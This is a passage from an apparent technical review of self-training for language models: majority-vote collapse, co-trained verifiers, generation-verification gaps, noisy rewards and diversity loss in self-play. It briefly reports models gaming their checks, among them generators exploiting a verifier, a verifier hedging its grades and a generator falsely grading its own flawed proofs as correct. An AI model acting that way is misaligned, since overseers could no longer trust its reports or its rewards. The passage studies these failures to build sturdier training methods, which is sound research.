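The mathematical model makes four predictions. The threshold should be sharp, it should fall roughly with the square of λ, and batch size should barely matter. Problems on which the model being trained starts out more than 79% sure should never collapse, however many there are. Simulations with real sampling and voting matched all four predictions.

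In a harder test, a small transformer had to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. It trained briefly with labels, then on its own votes. In one set-up, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, but all six did with 512 or more. Ding then built a version that runs the network on the original input and on the input with its halves swapped, then subtracts the second output from the first, so that any shift common to all inputs cancels. None of this version's 168 runs collapsed, but 335 of 336 did when Ding put back a strong shared term.

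This is good causal evidence, at least for this network, that collapse onto a single answer needs a shared direction. The theory was much less successful at predicting which conditions would collapse. Its main predictor was right for 71% of them, while always predicting collapse would have been right for 73%. The theory treats the coupling between problems as fixed, and some of the wrong predictions were for networks in which that coupling changed a lot during training. But another network, whose coupling changed much less, should have been safe and still collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding didn't establish why.

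Ding also tried rewarding the network for balancing its yes and no answers across each batch. This stopped it from giving the same answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network had learned an arbitrary rule that produced both answers equally often. Balanced answers therefore don't prove that the model is still solving the task.

Ding did not test pretrained language models, so it remains open whether this mechanism explains the jump between 128 and 512 maths problems. But it fits well with what Wilson and colleagues found. Wrong labels cancel out as long as they push in unrelated directions, and they don't cancel out along the direction that a shared parameter provides.

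### Training a verifier on the votes

*CoVerRL* tries to escape the trap by having the same model also act as a verifier. Each step works as follows:

1. **Vote.** The model writes 32 solutions to a problem, and the most common answer becomes a provisional label.
2. **Filter.** As verifier, the model checks up to eight of the solutions that reached this answer. If it accepts more than half, the problem stays in the batch. Otherwise the problem is dropped.
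3. **Balanced examples.** The model also checks a solution with the least common answer, as many times as it checked the majority solutions. It earns a reward for accepting the majority solutions and for rejecting the rare one.
4. **Self-correction.** Whenever the verifier rejects a solution, the model writes six revisions, which earn a reward if they reach the majority answer.
5. **Joint update.** One GRPO update trains the model on its solutions, verdicts and revisions together.

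The two roles share weights, as in Soft-SVeRL, but here the verdicts only determine which problems to keep and which solutions to revise. They don't directly set the generator's reward, so lenient grading doesn't increase that reward on a given problem.

Label accuracy rose from 75% to 88% on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and reward accuracy stayed above 90%. The average scores on three maths benchmarks and one science benchmark also improved for all three models:

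| Model | Before training | Vote only | With verifier, first attempt | With verifier, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.4% | 33.1% | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.8% | 30.0% | 33.2% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7% | 41.1% | 43.8% | 45.8% |

Averaging the published ablation scores for the smallest model in the same way shows where its gain came from:

| Version | First attempt | After correction |
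|---|---|---|
| Full method | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| No verifier filter | 34.6% | 36.8% |
| Verifier frozen | 33.4% | 33.5% |
| Usual clipping limit | 34.4% | 34.7% |
| Vote only, dropping problems with under 20% agreement | 35.2% | 35.0% |
| Vote only | 33.1% | 33.0% |

With a frozen verifier, scores fell almost to those of voting alone, and revising rejected solutions did not improve them. This is unsurprising, because the verifier caught only about 22% of wrong solutions early in training. By the end of a normal run, it caught nearly half of them and rejected only about 5% of correct ones.

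The clipping limit restricts how far one update can raise a token's probability. The full method raised this limit from 20% to 28% to keep outputs varied, and without that change it lost about two thirds of its advantage over voting alone. Voting alone collapsed with the higher limit, so each method ran with the setting that suited it. Still, much of the improvement evidently depends on combining the verifier with more varied output.

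The other important ablation, which lacked balanced examples, combined majority-vote labels with an existing method in which a model verifies its solution and then revises it. On the Llama model, the verifier ended up rejecting nearly every solution. Accuracy after correction dropped from around 0.45 to almost zero, and first-attempt accuracy then collapsed too. The researchers suggest that the verifier learns mainly from wrong solutions because they vary a lot, while solutions with the majority answer look alike. But this baseline also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, and normalised its advantages differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balance.

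Letting the verifier reason before giving its verdict also mattered. Without that reasoning, its responses shrank within 100 steps from over 500 tokens to little more than "The answer is correct" or "The answer is wrong", and it became much less accurate.

### Does the verifier add information or only delay the trap?

The verifier's training labels all come from votes. If a wrong majority passes the filter, training teaches the verifier to accept those solutions. But the verifier reads the working, while a vote counts only final answers. If most majorities are right, the verifier can learn from them what sound working looks like and then spot a flaw on a problem where the majority is wrong. This requires mistakes that are visible in the working and differ from problem to problem. A mistake repeated throughout the training set would produce wrong labels, and the verifier would learn to accept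 it.

The rise in label accuracy suggests that the verifier helped. A simple agreement threshold also improved the labels early on, but the benefit faded as the model's answers converged and fewer problems fell below the threshold.

It is much less clear that the verifier can catch the confident mistakes that make up the trap. *CoVerRL* reports that its verifier caught around 40% of wrong answers with more than 20% of the vote, but that includes answers shared by only 7 of 32 solutions, which is far from the case where 30 agree. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, which also trains one model in both roles on its own votes, the verifier's labels beat the majority's by over 5 points where agreement was low but only matched them where it was high. The paper's explanation is that confident majorities are already reliable. Its method then trains the verifier on those majorities, so any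 confident mistake enters the training data as a correct answer.

Models also seem especially lenient toward their own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) gave six models wrong answers to questions about medical images without revealing their source. Each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own.

The runs were also short. Two passes over the 7,500 training problems in MATH, in batches of 64, take about 230 steps, while the most stable vote-only run by He and colleagues lasted around 1,000 steps before it collapsed. A vote-trained verifier probably catches mistakes that are visible in the written steps but misses many confident ones. That would slow the trap without removing it, but confirming this would require longer runs that track near-unanimous wrong answers.

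The prospects are better when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In an experiment by He and colleagues, models combined given numbers to reach a target and then judged their own attempts. Reward accuracy dipped around step 200 as the generator exploited the verifier, but then recovered to above 50%, and true performance kept rising. Checking an answer takes only simple arithmetic, so the verifier had information that a vote doesn't provide.

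A different model can also supply new information. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B kept giving the same wrong answer. Other methods add a check from outside any language model. In *JURY-RL* (2026), the vote only selects a candidate answer, and the reward depends on a check by the proof checker Lean. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to correct popular wrong answers before their share of the vote can grow.

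## Generators that outgrow their verifier

Even a verifier with reliable labels can fall behind its generator. As the generator improves, it stops making the mistakes the verifier catches, so a growing share of its remaining mistakes are ones the verifier misses. Progress therefore depends on the generation-verification gap, which is how much better the verifier is at judging solutions than the generator is at producing correct ones.

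### What a generator can learn from selection

Suppose a generator solves a share *p* of its problems. Its verifier accepts a share *t* of the right solutions (the true-positive rate) and a share *f* of the wrong ones (the false-positive rate). Of all the solutions, *tp* are right and accepted, while *f*(1 − *p*) are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted solutions that are right is therefore

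$$\frac{tp}{tp+f(1-p)}$$

With *p* = 0.5, *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2, the share of accepted solutions that are right is 0.45 / 0.55, or 82%. A generator that learns to imitate the accepted solutions can move from 50% toward 82%. If its errors become so subtle that the verifier accepts 90% of them too, the share falls to 0.45 / 0.90, or 50%. The accepted solutions are then no better than the rest, so the generator learns nothing from the selection. The verifier still accepts 90% of right solutions, so only testing it on wrong ones would reveal the problem.

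Subtracting *p* from the formula gives the gain from selection:

$$\frac{p(1-p)(t-f)}{tp+f(1-p)}$$

The factor *t* − *f* is Youden's index, *J*, the same gap between acceptance rates that Dash and colleagues used to analyse noisy verifiers. The gain reaches zero when *J* does.

On hard problems, the false-positive rate matters most. If the generator is right only 1% of the time and the verifier has *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2, just 4% of the accepted solutions are right. Accepting every right solution would raise that share to 5%, while cutting *f* to 0.02 would raise it to 31%.

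### How much error training can tolerate

GRPO uses verdicts as rewards instead of as a filter, but *J* plays the same role. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how accuracy changes when a verifier's errors depend only on whether a solution is right. In its simplest form, their equation is

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

where η is the learning rate, σ is the standard deviation of the verdicts, and *t* here stands for time. If *J* is positive, accuracy climbs to 100%. If *J* is zero, accuracy drifts, and if *J* is negative, it falls to zero. Noise therefore affects the speed of learning but not its outcome, as long as *J* stays positive. At *J* = 0.5, learning takes roughly twice as long. A KL penalty changes this conclusion, because accuracy then settles where the reward's pull balances the penalty's, and that point is lower for a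 noisier verifier.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems and flipped the test verdicts at random. These are averages over five runs:

| *J* | Wrong solutions accepted | Right solutions rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
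| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model started at 12.8%, so the sign of *J* predicted the direction of learning well. The noisier runs were still behind when training ended after 1,410 steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether all the runs would reach the same accuracy.

At *J* = 0.3, false rejections did less harm than false acceptances, possibly because of σ, the spread of the verifier's verdicts. When a generator rarely succeeds, a verifier that rejects too much accepts almost nothing, so σ is small, and dividing by it gives each acceptance more weight. According to the equation, learning at the starting accuracy is more than twice as fast with false rejections as with false acceptances, although the calculated difference is only about 25% for groups of eight. Above 50% accuracy, learning is faster with false acceptances. The common advice to worry most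 about false acceptances may therefore apply mainly to generators that usually fail.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also used Python problems, to train an 8-billion-parameter model. Their main form of noise reversed the test results for a whole group of solutions at once, with a new random draw each time a problem came up. The average score stayed within 1 point of the noise-free 89.0 at up to 20% noise, and was 2 points lower at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

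This tolerance makes sense, because reversing a group's results reverses all its advantages. If that happens 30% of the time, the average advantage is still 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of its normal size and has the correct sign. Noise within groups did more damage. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 86.4 when results were reversed for individual solutions and 89.1 when they were reversed for whole groups.

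Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. The best score was 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier but only 70.4 with a 4-billion one, compared with 90.0 for real tests. These were single runs, but a loss of nearly 20 points is far more than 30% random noise caused. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, found a similar pattern across 58 studies. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the generator can learn to trigger may cause a plateau or collapse even if they are rare at first. (A later section covers how much occasional ground truth helps against such errors.)

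The controlled noise in both experiments also stayed at a fixed rate, whereas in co-training the error rates can change with the generator. Rad and colleagues leave that case to future work, but their equation can be applied to an example. Suppose a verifier always accepts 90% of right solutions, while its false-positive rate rises steadily from 20% when the generator is 50% accurate to 90% when it is 80% accurate. At 80% accuracy, *J* is zero and learning stops. If accuracy rose any further, *J* would turn negative and training would lower accuracy again. The generator therefore plateaus at 80%, even though *J* started at 0.7. Progress can restart only if the verifier learns to catch the new errors.

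### How well verifiers catch a strong generator's errors

Researchers have measured a large drop in the share of errors a verifier catches, though smaller than the one in that example. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Zhou and colleagues in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong solutions from weak generators but only 17% from strong ones. It also rejected 49% of right solutions on the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest quarter. These figures compare different generators, not one generator at different stages of training, but *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* found that a frozen verifier's error rate rose during training.

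For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, step by step. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written the solutions, most of which were proofs or other open-ended answers. Twenty-nine models then graded the same 1,860 steps. The study reports balanced accuracy, the average of the verifier's accuracy on right and wrong items. Doubling that and subtracting 1 gives Youden's index:

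| Verifier | *J* for single steps | *J* for whole solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.02 | 0.11 |

The weak verifiers failed because they accepted nearly every step. This problem would not have shown up on an easier benchmark such as ProcessBench, where Llama-3.3-70B scored 58 out of 100 at finding the first mistake. Here it scored 2.5. GPT-5, Gemini and Claude all caught Claude's errors most easily, and Claude was the weakest of the three at solving the problems. Gemini caught the smallest share of errors when it graded its own solutions.

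Pandit and colleagues also found that each model usually graded a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had solved correctly. This shows only that the models did better than accepting every step, since a verifier that accepts everything grades correctly exactly the steps the generator got right. Pandit and colleagues take the result as a hopeful sign that verifying is easier than solving. All of the models are from 2025, and newer ones are better at both writing and checking proofs, but co-training depends on whether checking improves as fast as writing.

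### A theory of the closing gap

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) models what happens as a single LLM improves from its own judgements. It builds on work by Song and colleagues, who proposed that the generation-verification gap is the source of such improvement.

In each round, the model writes several responses to a problem and scores them. It discards those with low scores, keeps the remaining response in which it has the most confidence, and trains on that one. Let *U*ₛ be the average uncertainty of an ordinary response, measured as its negative log probability, and *U*ᵥ the average uncertainty of the kept responses. Lower values are supposed to mean better performance. The theory assumes that the gap between the two drives both down:

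$$\frac{dU_s}{dt}=-\alpha E,\qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt}=-\beta E,\qquad E\approx k\,(U_s-U_v)-b$$

Here α and β set how fast the solver and the verifier improve, with α larger than β, and *k* and *b* are constants. The solution is an exponential curve that flattens out:

$$U_s(t)\approx U_{s,0}-\frac{\alpha\,\delta}{\alpha-\beta}\big(1-e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}\big)$$

where δ is the initial gap minus *b*/*k*, the gap that remains at the end.

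Suppose a solver starts at 100 and a verifier at 80, in arbitrary units where lower is better, and they stop improving when the gap between them shrinks to 5. If the verifier never improves (β = 0), the solver stops at 85. If the verifier improves a third as fast as the solver, the solver ends at 77.5 and the verifier at 72.5. An improving verifier can bring the solver below the verifier's starting score of 80, but both models still plateau.

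Sun and colleagues ran ten rounds of this training with several small models. For Phi-4-mini, the exponential curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty. Accuracy on the training problems rose from 30% to 45% for MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 73% to 89% for GSM8K.

A close fit is weak evidence here, since many processes that level off would fit such a curve over ten rounds. A larger problem is that greater certainty counts as progress in this theory, even though training on majority votes showed that models can become more certain of wrong answers. The method also selects partly for low uncertainty, so it would produce some gap even if the model's scores were meaningless. Since the theory assumes that a positive gap always improves both roles, it can describe a plateau but not a collapse.

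It does make one more demanding prediction, that outside help should raise the final level by about the same amount whenever the help arrives. To test this, Sun and colleagues added a limited number of answers from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. On MATH, Llama-3.2-3B reached 49.2% without help, 53.5% when all the help came in the first round, 52.7% when it was spread out, and 51.3% when it came in the eighth round. Phi-4-mini gained about one point whatever the timing. On GSM8K, the help made almost no difference to Phi-4-mini and slightly hurt Llama. Timing seems to matter less than whether the outside model has more knowledge, although Llama did somewhat better with early help.

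### How DeepSeekMath-V2 trains its verifier to keep up

DeepSeekMath-V2 keeps the gap open by spending more computation on verification. Shao and colleagues trained it to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language. The verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof, then grades the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. If an expert's grade for the proof is *s* and the verifier's is *s*′, the verifier earns

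$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|$$

provided that its answer follows the required format. With this formula, Singh and colleagues' verifier had learned to score every program near 0.5. Shao and colleagues report no such trouble. Their verifier started from a model already trained on mathematical reasoning, so it may have been good enough from the start for hedging not to pay.

The verifier could still earn full reward if it gave a flawed proof the right grade but cited a flaw that didn't exist. The researchers therefore trained a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported problems exist and justify the grade. Experts also provided its first labels, by scoring the verifier's analyses. The verifier's reward then became the product of the format, score and meta-verification rewards, so a correct grade based on an invented flaw could receive zero reward.

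The average quality score of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the grades stayed the same. But the meta-verifier that produced these scores also supplied the reward for raising them, so some of the increase could come from analyses that score higher without being better.

The generator had a related problem with honesty. When asked to write a proof and grade it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. Its reward therefore covers both the proof and the self-assessment:

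$$R=0.76\,R_{\text{proof}}+0.24\,R_{\text{score}}\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

The first term is the verifier's grade for the proof. The second is high when the generator predicts that grade and gives valid reasons. If the format is correct and the reasons for an accurate grade earn full marks, the possible rewards include these:

| Verifier's grade for the proof | Generator's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
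| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator gets a higher reward for admitting that a proof is flawed than for falsely claiming that it is correct, and a better proof gets a higher reward still. The generator can therefore raise its reward by finding and fixing errors before it submits. The formula also preserves a training signal on very hard problems. If all the proofs in a GRPO group fail, those with admitted flaws still get a higher reward than those falsely claimed to be correct, although the generator then learns only self-assessment from that group.

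As the generator improves, the verifier needs labels for proofs whose errors are harder to find. Shao and colleagues automated this in four steps:

1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, the model makes several meta-verification judgements. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest grade that any analysis gave, that grade becomes the label.
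4. If no reported problem survives, the label is 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are discarded.

This procedure completely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figure.

Theory also gives a reason to keep labelling fresh proofs. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies a verifier that checks reasoning step by step while the generator reacts to its verdicts. It compares a verifier trained on the reasoning that follows its own verdicts with one trained on examples of a generator responding to an expert. With the same number of examples, the verifier trained on the expert examples can accept wrong steps far more often, by a factor that grows with the complexity of the verifiers under consideration. In the paper's worst-case construction, one false rejection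 leads the generator to an error that the expert examples almost never contain. The generator's weights don't change in this construction, but training the generator would presumably make its output shift even more.

DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using a long search that wrote and checked many proofs. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own verifier.

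Shao and colleagues did not test the components separately, so it is harder to say which ones made the difference. They report no run with a frozen verifier, without the reward for self-assessment, or with human labels in the last two rounds. Their success shows that the whole recipe can work, but not that automatic labelling prevented a stall.

### What repeated checks can catch

The labelling procedure relies on repeated checks. If one check finds a particular error 10% of the time, the probability that at least one of 64 independent checks finds it is 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or 99.9%. If at least three checks must find it, the probability is still 96%.

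But more checks also produce more false alarms. A verifier that wrongly objects to a correct proof 5% of the time has a 96% chance of doing so at least once in 64 checks. Without meta-verification to remove these objections, rejecting a proof after any objection would reject almost every correct one.

The larger difficulty is that repeated checks share blind spots. Suppose that on each check, the verifier has a 20% chance of finding any given error in one half of all subtle errors, and no chance of finding those in the other half. A single check catches 10% of errors on average, but 64 checks catch only about half, and more checks would do no better. Every proof with an undetectable error gets the label 1, which teaches the next verifier to accept that error too. Meta-verification cannot help, because it only examines problems that a verifier has already reported.

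Using different models helps less than one might hope. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading models overlapped so much that their combined judgements carried about as much information as two independent votes.

How the checks are combined also matters. Pandit and colleagues took majority votes over up to 16 quick judgements by GPT-OSS-20B and found almost no improvement over one. Letting the model reason for longer raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9. Majority voting works best when a single check is usually right, and it will nearly always miss an error that each check finds only 10% of the time, so this result is consistent with the calculation above.

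*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla et al., 2025) found such a case and made some of the comparisons missing from DeepSeekMath-V2. It labelled solutions to maths problems in several ways without an answer key, then trained a 14-billion-parameter verifier on each set of labels. On ProcessBench, a verifier trained on labels from single checks scored 63.9, while one trained on step-by-step majority votes over 16 checks scored 67.5. Labels made with access to the correct answer gave a lower score than the majority votes, 66.4, possibly because the answer biased the judgement of individual steps.

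Adding a critique of the judgement made little difference. With a vote across 16 checks of the whole solution, a further round of critique raised the score from 66.6 to 66.9. For a verifier that explained its judgements, the score fell from 65.0 to 63.7. The critique rewrote the judgement instead of filtering out invented flaws, so it was not quite meta-verification. Still, the results suggest that repeating the checks may matter more than critiquing them, at least on easier problems.

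Rahman and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter generator using rewards from their best verifier that explains its judgements. The generator averaged 47.4% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 43.9% after training with an answer key. The verifier had learned from the labels in advance, so the result doesn't show whether it could keep up with a generator over many rounds.

### Searching for errors, then checking them

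Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, consider problems for which right solutions are rare and only human experts can confirm them. A verifier should then reject as many wrong solutions as possible while losing no more than a small, fixed share of right ones. In the notation used above, it should minimise *f* while keeping *t* above a set level, such as 95%. The number of solutions that experts must review for each right one they find is

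$$1+\frac{(1-p)f}{pt}$$

which is the selection formula turned upside down.

When GPT-OSS-120B judged whole solutions, the share of wrong ones it could reject under such a limit levelled off as the number of judgements rose to 64. Nie and colleagues therefore developed OSVerify, which splits the task in two. One model searches the solution for possible errors, first as a whole and then in smaller and smaller parts. Another judges each proposed error 16 times, deciding whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. A solution fails if enough of those judgements confirm any single error.

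Judging a specific error is easier than judging a whole solution, much as checking a solution is often easier than finding one. On research-level problems, the chance that GPT-OSS-120B would rank a random negative case below a random positive one rose from 68% for whole solutions to 90% for proposed errors. These are the shares of wrong solutions rejected when the method could lose at most 5% of right ones:

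| Problems | 16 votes on the whole solution | Search, then check | With a trained checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| Research-level | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

If 1% of solutions were correct, then at the Putnam rates a person would have to review about 65 solutions to find each correct one with voting, 32 with the two-part method and 12 with the trained checker. These numbers would probably be somewhat higher in practice, because Nie and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds using the correct solutions in the same test sets.

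The checker learned to recognise serious errors through GRPO training. For wrong solutions, its labels came from a model that could see the reference answer, so it did not learn only from its own judgement. The method can still miss any error the search never proposes. On Hard2Verify, the search had already reached that limit, so training had little left to improve.

Nie and colleagues tested their method on recent AI-generated mathematics. With stronger models, it found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints they examined, each presenting a major result. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions still held after correction. In a paper proving the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for over 50 years, the method found an error that human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed. Nie and colleagues did not use the method to reward a generator, so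 its effect on co-training is unknown.

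## Loss of diversity and methods that restore it

A verifier learns only about the errors in its training data, and in co-training most of those errors come from the generator. If the generator settles on a few ways of solving problems, the verifier keeps training on the same few mistakes. It may classify those perfectly and still miss new kinds of mistakes that the generator makes later. In self-play, the solver has nothing new to learn if the proposer keeps setting the same kind of problem, and the proposer gets little information about which problems are worth setting if the solver always gives the same answer.

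GAN researchers use the term mode collapse for this loss of diversity, in which a generator that should imitate thousands of kinds of image produces only a few. One early remedy, minibatch discrimination, let the discriminator compare the images in a batch, so it could identify near-copies as fake even if each was convincing by itself. The method could not detect a generator that repeated the same varied mix of images in every batch.

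### Why training narrows a model

Reinforcement learning narrows a model even when the reward doesn't favour narrowness. Suppose a proposer writes problems from three templates. A and B each earn a reward of 0.5 and C earns nothing. The proposer starts out using A 30% of the time, B 10% and C 60%. A plain policy-gradient update changes each template's log-odds score *zᵢ* at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\eta\,p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

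where *pᵢ* is how often the proposer uses the template, *rᵢ* is its reward and *r̄* is the average reward. A and B are equally good, but A's score rises three times as fast because the proposer tries it three times as often. By the time C has fallen to 1%, A has reached 95% and B has dropped to 4%. (In large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the speed but not the direction.)

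A penalty on repetition can prevent this. If each template's reward drops by that template's share of the batch, training ends with A and B at 50% each. R-Zero, a self-play system for maths, has such a penalty, but its proposer still loses diversity.

### What the measurements show

R-Zero trains a proposer and a solver from copies of one base model. The proposer gets the most reward for problems that split the solver's answers, and a repetition penalty lowers its reward for problems worded like others in the same batch. The solver learns from its own majority votes. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that the repetition penalty kept falling during training, which suggested that the questions were becoming more varied. But when GPT-4o compared each new question with the three most similar old ones, it judged 71% of new questions equivalent to an old one early in training and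 84% later.

They call this a diversity illusion and trace it to two flaws in the penalty. It covers only the current batch, so the proposer can return to old questions in a later round. It also measures only overlap in wording. A puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits shares few words with one about cars and wheels, but both require the same pair of equations. In the example above, a proposer could phrase template A in a hundred ways and incur almost no penalty.

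The solver's accuracy also fell. With a 4-billion-parameter model, R-Zero's average over seven maths benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 49.1% in three rounds, then dropped to 42.9% by the fifth.

The narrowing may begin well before accuracy falls. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, also ran R-Zero for five rounds and found that nearly all of the narrowing happened between the first and second rounds, after which the effective number of question types barely changed. Word overlap was flat from the start, so a team that tracked only word overlap would have missed the narrowing.

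The two groups disagree about which model size does worse. In Li and colleagues' runs, the 4-billion model lost nearly all of its gain, while an 8-billion model kept most of its gain. Dineen and colleagues found that after five rounds the 4-billion model had gained 8.2 points and the 8-billion one only 0.5. But Dineen and colleagues used different benchmarks, and they trained the solver on the proposer's stated answers instead of majority votes. R-Zero's decline is therefore real, but it depends on the set-up.

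Solvers also lose diversity. Chae and colleagues found that entropy fell in their self-play models, and that the solver's entropy stayed below the proposer's. They also measured pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. For example, a model that solves each of ten problems 10% of the time will solve nearly all of them within 50 attempts. A model that always solves five of them and never solves the rest scores five times higher on a single attempt but gains nothing from more attempts.

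The self-play models beat their base models at small *k* and fell behind at large *k*, although the deficit was not statistically significant. So self-play mostly made the models more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve. Chae and colleagues argue that self-play cannot produce solutions outside the base model's range. This fits what they measured on models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, but it is too strong if taken literally, because a language model gives some probability to almost any text.

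### Remembering which skills came up before

R-Diverse keeps R-Zero's loop and replaces its measure of repetition:

1. A coding model translates each question into a short Python function that solves it, with variables such as *x* in place of apples or rabbits.
2. An encoder turns the function into a vector. Two questions count as similar if their vectors point in similar directions, whatever their wording.
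3. A memory stores the vectors of questions from all earlier rounds, except those that were far too easy or too hard.
4. The proposer pays a penalty for similarity to the memory, on top of the penalty for repetition within the batch.
5. The solver trains on the new questions mixed with old ones, which make up 30% of its data.

The memory penalty is

$$P=\tfrac12\big[s_{\max}-0.5\big]_+ +\tfrac12\big[s_{\text{mean}}-0.25\big]_+$$

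where *s*\_max is the similarity to the closest stored question, *s*\_mean is the average similarity to all of them, and the brackets count negative values as zero. The first term discourages near-copies. The second discourages questions that copy no single predecessor but cover well-worn ground.

Suppose a question has a similarity of 0.9 to the most similar earlier question and an average similarity of 0.45 to earlier questions. Its penalty is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. The difficulty reward is at most 0.5, so at most 0.2 remains after the penalty. For a question with similarities of 0.6 and 0.25, the penalty is only 0.05.

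If every question in a GRPO group is equally stale, the penalty cancels out. Training can encourage fresher questions only if the proposer already writes them at least occasionally, which is a reason to start the penalty early.

These are the averages over seven maths benchmarks for the 4-billion model:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6% |
| R-Zero, round three | 49.1% |
| R-Zero, round five | 42.9% |
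| R-Diverse, round five | 52.6% |
| R-Diverse without old questions in the solver's data | 51.2% |
| R-Diverse without the skill measure | 50.5% |
| R-Diverse without the memory | 49.6% |

Variety and accuracy both increased. The share of new questions that GPT-4o judged equivalent to old ones fell from 59% to 53%, and the proposer's entropy recovered from 0.64 to 0.94. The proposer's problems also remained suitable under the penalty. In each round, the solver it was targeting correctly answered between 47% and 51% of a sample of the new questions.

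Without the memory, the model still scored about as well as R-Zero did at its peak, so measuring skills within each batch may be enough to prevent the decline. Part of R-Diverse's gain comes from replaying old questions to the solver, which helps prevent forgetting more than it adds variety.

The 8-billion model improved from 49.2% to 56.5%, compared with 54.7% for R-Zero, but its score on AIME 2025 fell from 16.7% to 12.2%. The five rounds included only 25 proposer steps and 75 solver steps in total. Even with the new penalties, GPT-4o classified more than half of the questions as duplicates of earlier ones. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the skill measure works only for problems with a procedure that code can express. It would be hard to apply to essays or legal advice.

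### Blocking random words

Vocabulary dropout restricts which tokens the proposer can use, without changing the reward. Before each batch, the algorithm samples a new mask that keeps each token in the vocabulary with a probability of, say, 75% and prevents the proposer from generating the others. The mask always keeps the few tokens needed for formatting. The proposer writes its problems, the solver attempts them, and GRPO updates the proposer as usual. The algorithm also uses masks when the trained proposer writes the problems for the solver.

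This makes it hard for the proposer to keep repeating a favourite template. If the template depends on ten different unprotected tokens, all ten are available in only about 6% of batches at a retention rate of 75% (0.75¹⁰), and in about 20% at a rate of 85%. The proposer can work around any one missing token, but it can't rely on a fixed substitute because the missing tokens keep changing.

Dineen and colleagues trained each version three times. With 75% retention, the proposers used 36–52% more distinct tokens over the run, even though fewer were available at any moment. The effective number of question types rose by about 15 for both model sizes. Accuracy rose only for the larger model. GPT-4.1-mini checked the problems from the last round:

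| Model and share of tokens kept | Problems of suitable difficulty | Of these, with a correct stated answer | Solver's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, 100% | 946 | 275 | 38.3% |
| 4 billion, 75% | 1,222 | 269 | 36.5% |
| 8 billion, 100% | 510 | 163 | 39.4% |
| 8 billion, 75% | 1,408 | 325 | 43.8% |

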